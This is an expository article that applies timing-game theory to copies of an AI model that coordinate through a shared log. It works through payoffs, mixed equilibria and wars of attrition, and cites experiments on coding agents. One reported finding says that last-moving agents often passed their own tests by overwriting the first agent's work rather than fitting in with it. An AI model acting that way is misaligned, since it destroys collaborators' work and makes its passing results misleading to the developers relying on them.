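# When copies of an AI model can each wait for the other to move first

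## The choice between acting and waiting

A large language model is a file of numerical weights, and a company can run many copies of it at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has the same weights but its own context (the text it has received and produced so far) and its own sampling (the random draw that picks each next piece of text). Developers often set several instances to work on one job and connect them through a shared log that every instance can read and write to. Each instance can then choose to act now or to wait, read what another instance has done, and act on that.

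Moving second can be a big advantage, because the second mover knows something the first did not. But if both instances do better by moving second, and both run the same model on nearly the same text, it is unclear which will go first. They may wait forever, move at the same moment, or lose time before one moves.

Such situations are timing games, in which players choose when to move as well as what to do. One kind is the war of attrition, in which players lose more the longer they wait, but whoever gives way first gets the worse role. John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists then applied it to price wars and bargaining (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988, *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*).

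An early design at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, closely resembled the set-up with a shared log. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin, describes equal-ranking agents (models that work in a loop with tools) that read one shared file to see what the others were doing, chose their own work and updated the file. A lock let only one agent write to the file at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three and spent most of their time waiting for locks. They also had a tool for waiting on another agent's work but rarely used it. The case gives an idea of how much time equal agents can lose over one shared file. However, it is a company's account of its own system, without published data, and queuing for a lock differs from holding back so that another agent goes first.

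### The interface example

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each player gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. Here, an instance "prefers" or "wants" an outcome if that outcome gives it a higher payoff, whether or not the model has desires.

The game runs in rounds. In each round, both instances choose between "act" and "wait", and neither sees the other's choice until the round ends. If exactly one acts, it is the leader and earns L. The other reads the log, replies as the follower and earns F. If both act in the same round, they tie and each earns B. If both wait, another round begins. When F exceeds L, the game has a second-mover advantage.

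To illustrate the theory, suppose two instances of a model are building two parts of one program, one that stores records and one that displays them. The parts connect through an interface, which specifies the names of functions, their arguments and the format of the data passed between the parts. The first instance to publish an interface in the log has to keep to it, even if it later proves awkward for that instance's own part, so L = 2. The second fits its part to that interface, so F = 4. If both publish at once, their interfaces clash and neither part works, so B = 0. If neither ever publishes, there is no program, so endless waiting also has a payoff of 0.

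The clash is realistic. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) lists a "missing interface contract" among the failures of agents that work side by side. In one case, one agent wrote a library and another wrote its tests, but neither had a complete description of the interface between them. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) built tasks in which a script changed a helper function while a model, without knowing about the change, wrote code that called it. In 105 of 108 runs, the two pieces passed their tests alone and failed together. A short message describing the finished change rescued 89 of 108 runs. These tasks were designed to produce clashes, and the same team found one clash in 834 runs on pairs of real, already reviewed changes. So a clash is very likely when an agent doesn't know that an interface it uses has changed, but nobody knows how often that happens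 in daily work.

The gap between F and L rests on weaker evidence. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two instances of one model separate coding tasks that had to share an interface. Across six pairings of an open-weight model with a coding tool, the instances got both tasks right in an average of 53% of cases when they worked at the same time, and 71% when one worked after the other. That supports putting B below the payoffs of taking turns, but because each score is for the pair, it can't show whether L differs from F. On tasks that required incompatible edits to the same code, an instance passed its own tests more often when it moved last and could see the history of edits. However, last movers often did this by overwriting the first mover's work rather than fitting in with it. The values 2 and 4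 are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "noisy" timing games, in which a player can see whether the other has moved before making its own move, from "silent" ones, in which each must decide in advance when to move. A shared log makes the game noisy only if the instances read it in time. Otherwise, they can still be playing something close to the silent game. When Mediratta and colleagues gave instances of Claude Opus 4.8 a message channel, about a third of the messages went unread, and the recipient read only 21 to 23% before making its first edit.

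### Equilibrium, chance and delay

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The shortest version of the interface example has one round, and the job lapses if both instances wait. In one equilibrium, one instance (the leader) publishes and the other (the follower) waits. The leader's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it also waited, and the follower's would fall from 4 to 0 if it also published. Swapping the roles gives a second equilibrium. Both equilibria require the two instances to act differently, and the payoffs give no reason to choose one equilibrium over the other.

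A mixed strategy leaves the choice to chance. Suppose each instance publishes with probability *p*, independently of the other. Publishing succeeds only if the other waits, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*), while the expected payoff of waiting is 4*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, where neither instance can gain by changing its own probability. This is a symmetric equilibrium, one in which all players use the same strategy. The instances take different roles with probability 4/9, both wait with probability 4/9, and both publish with probability 1/9. Each has an expected payoff of 4/3, which is less than the 2 it would get in the worse role, as the leader, if the other were certain to wait.

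If each instance serves a different developer, as in the experiments of Mediratta and colleagues, it makes sense to give each its own payoff. If both serve one user and only the finished program counts, they have no reason to compete over roles. If success is then worth 3 to each, whoever leads, the same calculation gives *p* = 1/2, and the roles differ in half of all cases, compared with 4/9 when the instances were competing. Most of the failures remain even with a common goal, because they come from two players having the same strategy and no way to tell who should do what.

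With more rounds, discounting makes a payoff count for less the later it comes. At a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a leader who publishes after five rounds of waiting earns 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.2, and the follower earns about 2.4. Together they earn about two-fifths less than if the leader had published at the start.

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game about copies, differs from the interface example. Each of two players may cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. If two copies are bound to choose alike, that helps them, since neither can exploit the other. In the interface example, choosing alike is the problem, because the copies gain nothing when both publish or both wait.

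### Three orders of payoff

Three comparisons determine what kind of timing problem two instances have. *Competing for market shares* (2019), an experimental study, names them. The second-mover advantage is the follower's gain over the leader (F against L), the value of commitment is the leader's gain over simultaneous play (L against B), and the value of information is the follower's gain over simultaneous play (F against B). In the interface example, they are 2, 2 and 4, respectively.

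| Order | What each instance prefers | An example | The question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| F above L above B | That the other leads, though leading beats a clash | Publishing an interface: F = 4, L = 2, B = 0 | Who gives way, and after how long? |
| F above B above L | That the other leads, and a tie rather than leading | A tedious repair: F = 4, B = 2, L = 1 | Will anyone lead, or do both hold out for a tie? |
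| L above F | To lead | Claiming the better of two tasks: L = 4, F = 2, B = 0 | How often do both rush in and collide? |

The repair in the second row might be fixing a broken set of tests. A copy that starts alone does all the work, two copies that start together split it, and a copy that waits long enough finds it done.

Competing firms are the standard examples for the other two rows. Two firms that compete on price usually gain by announcing first rather than simultaneously, and gain more by responding to the rival's announcement. Firms that compete on quantity usually want to commit first. Von Stengel (2003) explained this split in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*. Suppose a symmetric game between two firms has a single symmetric equilibrium, and each firm's payoff from its best reply only rises or only falls as the rival's choice increases. Then the follower earns either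 more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. He inferred that such firms either both want to move second or both want to move first, which makes it hard to say which firm would lead.

The middle row cannot occur in those games. A leader can always announce what it would have chosen in simultaneous play, so leading is never worse for it than a tie. L can fall below B only if the leader alone bears some burden, such as the repair.

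In the third row, the danger is acting too soon. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014), which analyzes games whose payoffs vary randomly over time, shows that when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's, there is a positive probability that both move at once. The paper calls this "the price of preemption". Two instances can therefore tie because both are trying to lead, so a tie in the log doesn't prove that either was trying to hold back.

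### Deadlock, ties and costly delay

In a deadlock, every instance waits, and the log stays empty until someone outside the system steps in. In a tie, two instances write entries at almost the same moment, neither having seen the other's. In a delay, the log stays empty for a while, then one instance writes an entry and another replies, so only time is lost.

Scores and snapshots can mislead about which of these outcomes has occurred. In the interface example, a tie and a deadlock both score 0, so the score alone can't distinguish them, though the log would show which one occurred. A deadlock and a delay look identical in the fifth round because they differ only in what the instances would do later. Cursor's twenty agents were mostly delayed rather than deadlocked, since they still got some work done. Lin also reports an agent forgetting to release its lock, which could have caused a true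 deadlock if nothing forced the lock open. One outcome can also follow another, as when two instances wait a long time and then publish in the same round. In some of Mediratta and colleagues' failed runs, the two instances agreed on a sound design but came close to a deadlock over a single step, because each left the merging to the other.

Whether there is a last round is one of four facts that decide between these outcomes. A time limit rules out endless waiting, but the result depends on what happens when time runs out. Suppose both instances must act at the deadline. In the repair example, each then does better to wait, since waiting yields 4 rather than 2 if the other acts early, and 2 rather than 1 if the other also waits. Both therefore wait and tie at the deadline. In the interface example, an instance that expects the other to wait until the deadline has a reason to publish early,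 because doing so yields 2 rather than 0. Hamilton and Slutsky's games, which have only an early and a late period, isolate this effect.

Hendricks and colleagues study games in which a player does better by following than by leading or tying, and in which the leader's payoff falls with time. They show that both players waiting until the end is an equilibrium if and only if neither could get more by leading at the start than it gets by waiting. The interface example doesn't meet this condition, because an instance that knew the other would never publish would do better to publish and get 2. If two instances deadlock there, at least one is following a rule that is not a best response to the other's.

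The choice also depends on whether an instance loses anything by waiting. If it doesn't, publishing next round is as good as publishing now, and the other instance may have published by then, so no round is ever clearly the one in which to act. This changes when waiting brings a loss. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) gives the standard result that, in equilibrium, a player choosing its moment at random weighs the loss from a little more delay against the chance that its rival gives way in the meantime. Long delays are then possible even if no player makes a mistake.

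Random choice separates two instances only if their draws are independent. For illustration, if each instance's probability of publishing stays at 1/3 in every round and the draws are independent, the first round in which either publishes has a single leader 80% of the time and a tie 20% of the time. If both instances draw the same random numbers, they publish in the same round or not at all, so the first publication is always a tie. If they draw no random numbers and both follow the rule "publish once the log has an entry", they deadlock, whatever the payoffs.

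When time runs in rounds, instances that randomize independently will still sometimes tie by moving in the same round. In continuous time, ties have probability zero in equilibrium, according to Hendricks and colleagues, whereas in discrete time the equilibria depend closely on how the game treats ties. Rounds are probably the better model for instances, which check a log at intervals and take time to write an entry.

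Finally, the choice depends on whether anything distinguishes the instances. Symmetry breaking is any process by which identical instances come to take different roles, for example by chance or by a label such as a number, a start time or an assigned role. The rule "the lower number publishes" immediately selects one of the two pure-strategy equilibria, without a tie. Without a label, those equilibria are still easy to find but hard to use. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) uses mixed strategies for this reason, because pure strategies leave a second conflict, over who takes which role, outside the model.

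Mediratta and colleagues found some evidence that roles help in practice. When they showed each instance of Claude Opus 4.8 its partner's task along with its own, the instances named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of their conversations about incompatible edits. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. The instances chose whether to name an owner, and they may have done so more often on easier tasks, which would explain part of the difference.

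## Games with an early and a late period

The smallest game in which players choose their own order of moves has two periods, early and late. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) proposed two versions in *Endogenous timing in duopoly games*. They wrote about duopolies, which are markets with two sellers, but the set-up fits any two players.

In the version with observable delay, the players first announce simultaneously whether they will move early or late, and these announcements are binding. If they picked different periods, the late mover sees the early mover's action before choosing its own. If they picked the same period, they choose their actions simultaneously, and each knows that the other is doing so.

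In a game with action commitment, players make no announcements. In the early period, each player either fixes an action or waits. A player that waits learns what the other did and must then act in the late period. A player that acts early doesn't know whether the other is acting too, so it may choose an action that suits a leader and find that the other has done the same.

Under observable delay, two instances with a shared log would each write "I will publish the interface" or "I will fit mine to yours" before either designs anything. Under action commitment, an instance designs and publishes an interface straight away and finds out afterwards whether the other did the same. A log without a rule about announcements is probably closer to action commitment, especially if instances read as few messages before their first edit as those studied by Mediratta and colleagues did.

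### The timing matrix

With observable delay, choosing a period is itself a game. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010) present it as a two-by-two matrix in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*. The version below uses the payoffs L, F and B, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other moves early | Other moves late |
|---|---|---|
| **Move early** | B, B | L, F |
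| **Move late** | F, L | B, B |

If both players pick the same period, they play the same simultaneous game whichever period it is, so B appears in both the early-early and late-late corners.

In the interface example (F = 4, L = 2, B = 0), there are again two equilibria with one leader and one follower, and a symmetric one in which each instance moves early with probability *p*. Moving early then yields *p*B + (1 − *p*)L on average, and moving late yields *p*F + (1 − *p*)B. The two are equal when

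*p* = (L − B) / ((L − B) + (F − B)).

With the example's numbers, *p* = 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3. Each instance earns 4/3 on average, and the two fail to separate in 5/9 of cases. These results are the same as in the single round in which the job lapses if both wait, because a lapsed job and a clash are both worth 0.

In the log, however, four-fifths of the failures happen when two instances both hold back in the early period and then publish at the same time in the late period, without having seen each other's interface. They must publish then because there is no later entry to wait for. The deadline therefore turns a deadlock, where neither instance acts, into a tie, where both do. That helps in the repair example, where a tie gets the tests fixed, but not in the interface example, where the two interfaces clash.

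A larger second-mover advantage makes the instances less likely to take different roles. If F rises from 4 to 20 while L and B stay the same, *p* falls to 1/11, and the roles differ in only about 17% of cases. Average earnings still rise, to about 1.8, because the follower earns so much more when the roles differ. They always stay below 2, because an instance that moves early gets 2 only if the other waits, and in this equilibrium waiting earns no more on average than moving early.

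Making ties less bad also makes them more common. If each instance got half of a leader's payoff from a tie (B = 1), each would move early with probability 1/4, and they would choose the same period in 5/8 of cases. Each would still earn more, 1.75 on average.

The same matrix covers the other orders of payoff. The figures in the last row come from an example about competing firms, explained below.

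| Order | Example | Best choice of period | Result in the symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| F above L above B | Publishing an interface: 4, 2, 0 | The opposite of the other's | Early with probability 1/3; roles differ in 4/9 of cases |
| F above B above L | A tedious repair: 4, 2, 1 | Late, whatever the other does | Both late |
| L above F above B | Claiming the better of two tasks: 4, 2, 0 | The opposite of the other's | Early with probability 2/3; roles differ in 4/9 of cases |
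| L above B above F | Two firms choosing quantities: 18, 16, 9 | Early, whatever the other does | Both early |

Copies can therefore fail equally often whether they are better off leading or following. When two copies compete for the better task, most of their failures are early collisions, while in the interface example most are late collisions.

With action commitment, two early movers may do worse than two late ones. If each player gets D when both commit early to a leader's action, the probability of moving early becomes *p* = (L − B) / ((L − B) + (F − D)), so a lower D makes each player less likely to move early. For two clashing interfaces, D and B are both 0, so *p* doesn't change.

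### When following pays

Suppose two identical firms sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price equal to 12 minus the total quantity they produce. If they choose quantities simultaneously, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm moves first, its best choice is to produce 6. The other's best reply is 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 to the follower's 9. These figures are the simplest case of the formulas in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996), which cover firms with different costs. If both firms produce 6 in the hope of leading, the price drops to zero and neither earns anything. Economists call this Stackelberg warfare, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analyzed leading and following among firms.

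Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices. Each firm's sales equal 100 minus its own price plus half the other's price. If they choose at the same time, each charges about 66.7 and earns 4,444. If one chooses first, it charges 71.4 and the other responds with 67.9. The leader earns 4,464 and the follower 4,605.

Whether it is better to lead or follow depends on the slope of the best replies, meaning whether a player wants to do more or less of something when the other does more of it. When firms choose how much to produce, best replies slope down. Each firm wants to produce less if its rival produces more, so a leader can make its rival cut back by producing a lot. When firms choose prices, best replies slope up, because each wants to charge more if its rival does. Gal-Or's *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985) showed that, with identical players,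 the leader does better than the follower when best replies slope down and worse when they slope up.

van Damme and Hurkens (1998), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, give a short proof for identical firms that compete on price. The leader raises its price above the simultaneous level, because it knows that the follower will raise its price in response. The follower raises its own price by less, and so undercuts the leader. It could have copied the leader's price, in which case the two would have earned the same, but it earns more by undercutting. The leader would have preferred to be copied, so it earns less than that common amount. Yet it still earns more than in simultaneous play, since it could have kept to the simultaneous price and chose not to. Hence F is above L, and L is above B.

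In the pricing example with observable delay, the firms rarely move in different periods, because leading is worth only about 20 more than moving at the same time, while following is worth about 160 more. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm moves early with probability 0.11, so both wait and set their prices simultaneously in 79% of cases.

Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann extend the analysis to players whose best replies slope up in some places and down in others. The result depends on the slopes at the simultaneous equilibrium and on whether each player gains or loses when the other does more. Suppose both gain or both lose. If both best replies slope up, the result is the two equilibria with a leader and a follower. If both slope down, the players move simultaneously. If one slopes up and the other down, there is a single equilibrium, in which the player whose best reply slopes down leads.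 This can happen in contests for a prize, where the favorite tries harder when the underdog does, but the underdog eases off when the favorite tries harder, so the underdog leads. Identical players can't settle their roles this way, because their best replies have the same slope.

Slopes also only make sense for actions that can be ordered, like prices. Two interfaces have no order, so the theory of slopes neither supports nor undermines the assumption that the follower earns more in the interface example.

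### What a leader can secure

A leader that can commit to the action it would have chosen in simultaneous play can always earn at least B. This holds only if simultaneous play has an equilibrium in which each player takes one definite action, and the follower has only one best reply to the leader's action in that equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove more generally that when a leader can also commit to a mixed strategy, its equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its equilibrium payoffs in simultaneous play.

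F can be above B, and B above L, only if one of these conditions fails. In the repair example, splitting the work isn't the kind of equilibrium the argument requires, because a copy that sees the other start does best by leaving the job to it.

Matching pennies is the standard example without any burden on the leader. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If they move simultaneously, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which gives each an average of 0. If one player moves first and the other sees the coin, the second always wins, so L = −1, B = 0 and F = 1. Waiting is therefore better whatever the other player does, because it yields 1 rather than 0 against an early mover and 0 rather than −1 against a late one. Both wait until the late period and earn 0 on average.

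A leader can't protect itself in these games by randomizing, because the follower sees the action that results. Von Stengel and Zamir's result still holds, but it concerns a follower that sees only the leader's probabilities. A shared log would normally show what an instance did, which is the bad case for the leader. In *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership*, Karp, Schmidt and Streekstra (2024) use this point to criticize models that force players to move at the same time. If a player were about to randomize and its rival could reply a moment later without penalty, the rival would always wait for the outcome.

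In *Endogenizing the order of moves in matrix games*, Hamilton and Slutsky (1993) studied how much the choice of timing matters in games with two players who have two actions each. If each player has an action that is best whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, choosing the order makes no difference to equilibrium payoffs. If the only equilibrium is mixed, choosing the order makes a difference only when some pair of definite actions would leave both players better off than simultaneous play. Matching pennies has no such pair, since one player's gain is the other's loss.

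Leading can also fail to help if the leader commits only partly. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* examines leaders that can rule out some of their actions without settling on one. If the leader's options are consecutive ranges that don't overlap, it earns between its payoff from simultaneous play and the payoff of a leader that commits fully. With other sets of options, it can earn less than its lowest payoff from simultaneous play. An instance that writes "the interface will use one of these three formats" has made a partial commitment, so the guarantee for leaders doesn't necessarily apply.

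### Ways to pick a leader

When both players prefer to follow but would rather lead than tie, the matrix has two equilibria, each with a different player leading. Economists have tried to find a reason for players to expect one over the other. Van Damme and Hurkens use risk dominance, a concept that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in 1988 to compare the risks of two equilibria when players don't know which one to expect.

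In a two-by-two game, the test calculates what each player would lose at an equilibrium by switching alone to its other action, then multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is less risky. In the interface example, the leader would lose 2 by waiting and the follower would lose 4 by publishing, so the product is 8. Swapping the roles also gives 8, so neither equilibrium is less risky by this test.

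Any difference between the instances would break the tie. Suppose the instance that builds the display earns 3 by leading, because its part is hard to adapt to someone else's interface. The product is then 12 if it leads and 8 if the other instance does, so it should lead. Even a payoff of 2.01 would be enough. But both instances must know about the difference and agree on which of them it favors. If each judges only from its own context, both may conclude that the other should lead.

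The full method takes more work. Each player starts by guessing how strongly the other expects one equilibrium rather than the alternative, treating every level of confidence as equally likely. It works out how the other would act at each level, then finds its own best reply. The theorist then gradually shifts the weight from these guesses to the players' actual strategies, until the strategies form an equilibrium of the real game.

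Van Damme and Hurkens applied this method to action commitment and found that the firm with lower costs leads when firms choose quantities. It has more to gain from committing and loses less if both commit. They found that it also leads when firms choose prices, even though following is the better role, because waiting is riskier for it. The simple product test selects the other firm as leader in the price game, so the test is unreliable when players have more than two actions. They also considered letting the firm with more to gain from following take that role, and choosing the order with the higher total profit. Both criteria give the same answer as the full method.

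Karp and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about elections without using risk dominance. In their model, two candidates choose when to announce a policy, and each would rather announce second. The weaker candidate is usually certain to lose by going first, and so is more willing to keep waiting. The stronger candidate foresees this and announces early to avoid the drawbacks of waiting. The stronger candidate gives up the better role but is still more likely to win.

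Even when the players clearly differ, which one is predicted to lead can depend on the number of periods. Van Damme and Hurkens showed this for firms that choose quantities. In their two-period game, the low-cost firm leads. If an earlier period is added, the low-cost firm can safely wait in it, because if the other firm also waits, the two-period game remains and the low-cost firm leads. The high-cost firm expects its rival to wait, so it commits at once. With four periods the low-cost firm leads again, and the leader keeps alternating as the number of periods grows. They took this as a sign that a model with separate periods represents commitment poorly in longer games. For instances that check a log in rounds, this would mean that one extra check before a deadline could reverse the roles.

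None of these methods can pick a leader when the players are identical, because the risks, the gains from following and the total payoffs are the same for both orders, and neither player is more willing to hold out. Van Damme and Hurkens accept this and write that a definite prediction needs at least one asymmetry. For price-setting firms with equal costs, they note that the full method leads to a mixed equilibrium, even though both equilibria with a leader are less risky than any mixed one. The method doesn't allow an arbitrary choice between these two better equilibria, so identical players end up in a worse one.

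### Mixed equilibria and small gains from waiting

Under action commitment, the firms that choose quantities have a third equilibrium without randomizing, in which both commit early to the simultaneous quantity of 4. This equilibrium is weak because, if a firm's rival commits to 4 or waits, the firm earns 16 whether it waits or commits to 4. If the rival commits to any other quantity, the firm earns more by waiting, since it can adjust. Hamilton and Slutsky therefore considered this outcome less plausible than those with a leader and a follower. Later work found that even a tiny cost of leading, such as the cost of storing goods made early, eliminates it.

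Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa (2009), in *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game*, showed that this conclusion changes once players may randomize. With a small cost of leading, *c*, identical firms have exactly one mixed equilibrium, and it is symmetric. For the firms in the example above, each commits early with the probability *q* that solves

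(1 − *q*)²(2 + *q*) / (1 + 2*q*)² = *c*.

As the cost approaches zero, *q* approaches 1, and both firms almost certainly commit early to quantities close to 4. As the cost approaches 2, the amount a leader gains over a tie, *q* falls to zero. It falls steeply at first, reaching one half at a cost of about 0.16, or 1% of the profit from simultaneous play. At that cost, the firms take different roles half the time, both move early a quarter of the time, and both move late a quarter of the time.

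Matsumura and colleagues found the same limit for firms that choose prices. Such firms would rather follow, yet when leading costs almost nothing, both almost certainly commit early in any mixed equilibrium. With observable delay, the price-setting firms in the earlier example usually both waited. So identical firms mostly move at the same time under either set of rules, but early under action commitment and late under observable delay. Laboratory players also often move at the same time. *To commit or not to commit* reports that outcomes with a leader and a follower were extremely rare under action commitment.

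Researchers disagree about what happens when identical firms choose quantities and leading is free. Van Damme and Hurkens infer that their method must then end in a mixed equilibrium. Matsumura and colleagues, citing Hamilton and Slutsky, state that no equilibrium in this case involves randomizing over when to move. Their formula is consistent with this, because at zero cost its only solution is *q* = 1, so the only symmetric outcome is that both firms produce early.

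The limit doesn't carry over to the interface example. A firm that fears a tie can hedge by choosing a quantity between the leader's 6 and the simultaneous 4. At *q* = 1/2, an early mover produces 4.5 and loses little by committing early, whether or not its rival does too. An instance can't hedge this way, because two different interfaces clash however cautiously each was written. If publishing early reduces an instance's payoff by *c*, the symmetric probability of publishing early is (2 − *c*)/6. Raising *c* from zero to 0.16 lowers this probability only from 0.33 to 0.31, and even when *c* is zero, the instances both publish early or both wait in 5/9 of cases.

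Larger groups behave differently from pairs. Matsumura (1995), in *Essays in Oligopoly with Endogenous Sequencing*, analyzed any number of firms choosing quantities over any number of periods. When there are more than two firms, they never all move one after another in equilibrium. If storing goods has a small cost, equilibria without randomizing exist only when there are exactly two periods, and in every such equilibrium all firms but one produce early. The model does not determine which of several identical firms waits.

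All these results depend on early movers being unable to change their choices. Matsumura also studied firms that first announce a price and may later cut it but not raise it. In what he calls the most natural case, with substitute products and best replies that slope up, the only equilibrium outcome is simultaneous play. An instance that can rewrite its interface after the other has built its part to fit is even less committed than these firms, so the follower's payoff of 4 is no longer secure.

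## Waiting with no last round

A player can wait only once in a game with an early and a late period, but many jobs let an instance wait repeatedly. An instance that finds the log empty can keep checking it for as long as the job stays open. If each extra minute of waiting leaves an instance worse off, the two instances are in a war of attrition.

### From animal displays to a general theory

Maynard Smith wanted to explain why animals of one species often settle contests over food or territory by display rather than by injuring each other. In his model, two animals each choose how long they are prepared to display. The one prepared to stay longer wins a prize worth *V*, and both lose an amount equal to the time the contest lasted.

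Bishop, Broom and Southwell (2019), in *Chris Cannings*, describe how this became a theorem. Maynard Smith saw that no fixed waiting time could be stable, because if every animal left after ten minutes, one that stayed a moment longer would win every contest. He concluded that animals must draw their times from an exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event whose chance per unit of time never changes. His argument was incomplete, and the mathematician Chris Cannings took that as a challenge. Cannings and his student Tim Bishop proved that the exponential rule is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once a whole population follows it, a rare mutant with a different rule can't spread.

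Bishop and Cannings then let the cost and the reward change during the contest. If *g*(*x*) is the cost of a contest of length *x* and *f*(*x*) is the winner's reward, an animal still displaying at *x* gives way at the hazard rate *g*′(*x*)/*f*(*x*), the marginal cost of continuing divided by the reward. Their proof uses the fact that in any mixed equilibrium, all the quitting times an animal might choose must do equally well against an opponent that follows the rule, because otherwise the animal would do better to drop the worse ones.

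*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* covers the general two-player version. It assumes that following is better than either leading or tying, and that the leader's payoff falls with time. Both conditions hold in the interface example once each copy loses something by waiting. The players need not be identical, and the payoffs can follow almost any pattern over time.

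### How fast each player gives way

Let *v* be the second-mover advantage, F − L, and let *c* be what each instance loses per minute while the log stays empty. Suppose one instance has waited until now and is deciding whether to publish or to wait a very short time, *dt*, longer. Waiting costs *c dt*. If the other instance publishes at hazard rate λ, there is a chance of λ *dt* that it does so in that time, which would be worth *v*. The instance is willing to randomize only if the two amounts are equal:

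*c* = λ*v*, so λ = *c*/*v*.

Both instances publish at this rate, so the first publication comes at rate 2*c*/*v*, after an average delay of *v*/(2*c*) minutes. Each instance follows half the time, which is worth *v*/2 on average. But each also loses *c* per minute during the delay, or *v*/2 on average, which cancels the whole expected gain from following.

In the interface example, *v* = 2. If *c* = 0.1, each instance publishes at a rate of 0.05 per minute and the average delay is 10 minutes. An instance earns 3 on average from the two roles and loses 1 by waiting. That leaves 2, the same as it would have earned by leading at the start. The delay varies a lot, exceeding 10 minutes in 37% of cases and 30 minutes in 5%. Because the rate never changes, two instances that have already waited half an hour should expect to wait another 10 minutes.

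A larger prize for following doesn't make either instance better off. Doubling *v* or halving *c* doubles the average delay and leaves the net payoff at 2. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, call this feature "rather unsatisfactory", because a contestant would do just as well by refusing every contest.

Hendricks and colleagues show that the same reasoning works when payoffs change over time. The hazard rate at time *t* becomes −L′(*t*)/(F(*t*) − L(*t*)), the speed at which the leader's payoff is falling divided by the gain from following. They also prove that neither player can have a positive probability of moving at one exact moment partway through. If an instance had a 20% chance of publishing at exactly minute 12, the other would never publish just before then, since it could wait a moment and perhaps follow. The first instance would then gain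 nothing by waiting through those last moments, so it would do better to publish earlier.

### The interface example in rounds

Instances that check a log at intervals can tie, which the continuous model rules out. The figures below are original calculations from the example's assumed payoffs (F = 4, L = 2, B = 0), with a discount factor of 0.9 per round and no last round.

Let *p* be the probability that an instance publishes in a given round, if nobody has published yet. As in the one-round game, publishing yields 2(1 − *p*) on average, and waiting yields 4 if the other publishes. If the other waits too, the instance faces the same situation one round later. Since it is indifferent between publishing and waiting in that round as well, the round is worth 2(1 − *p*) to it, discounted by 0.9. The two choices are equally good when

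2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) × 2(1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 9*p*² + 12*p* − 1 = 0, which gives *p* ≈ 0.079. Each instance earns about 1.84, and both wait for 5.6 rounds on average before anyone publishes. Both publish in the same round in only 4% of cases. Together the instances earn about 3.7, compared with 6 if one had published at the start, and nearly all of the difference comes from delay.

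The next table shows how the result responds to changes in the example, one at a time.

| Change | Chance of publishing per round | Average rounds of waiting | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.079 | 5.6 | 1.84 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 0.010 | 51 | 1.98 |
| Following pays 20 | 0.011 | 45 | 1.98 |
| A tie pays 1 | 0.084 | 5.2 | 1.92 |

Reducing the penalty for waiting, or raising the payoff for following, mostly makes the instances wait longer. When the payoff for following is 20, they wait for 45 rounds and still end up with slightly less than 2 each. A milder clash makes them publish a little sooner, because with no last round it makes only publishing safer. In the game with two periods, it made each instance less likely to move early, because two instances that both held back clashed anyway, so a milder clash made holding back safer too.

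The payoff is below 2 because of the risk of a clash, and shorter rounds reduce that risk. If the instances checked the log twice as often, with the same discounting over time, each would earn 1.91. All these figures assume that each instance picks its best reply to the other. Copies that jointly chose one rule would publish more often and earn more.

### Equilibria in which one player gives way at once

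Every war of attrition between two players with known payoffs also has equilibria without delay, provided that giving way at the start is better than neither player ever giving way. In the simplest kind, one player gives way immediately and the other plans never to give way (Levin 2004, *Wars of Attrition*, lecture notes first written by Jeremy Bulow).

The follower loses nothing by planning to wait forever because, as Myatt (2005) points out in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, a player that expects its opponent to quit at once never has to carry out that plan. Even if the leader hesitates for a minute, waiting remains the follower's best choice as long as it still expects the leader to publish the next moment.

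There is a range of other equilibria between instant publication and the symmetric equilibrium. Hendricks and colleagues show that one player, but not both, may move at the start with any probability, after which both give way at the usual rates. If the first instance publishes at the start with probability *q*, the second earns 2 + 2*q* and the first earns 2, so a higher *q* helps the second without hurting the first. The theory alone doesn't determine *q* or which instance is the one that may publish at the start.

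Identical players cannot make this choice, because Nalebuff and Riley state that asymmetric equilibria are impossible in a homogeneous population. Any visible label makes them possible, even one that doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Their biological example is a bird population in which two color types meet at a boundary. If each color aggressively defends a different part of the trees, both fight less, even though color doesn't affect a territory's value.

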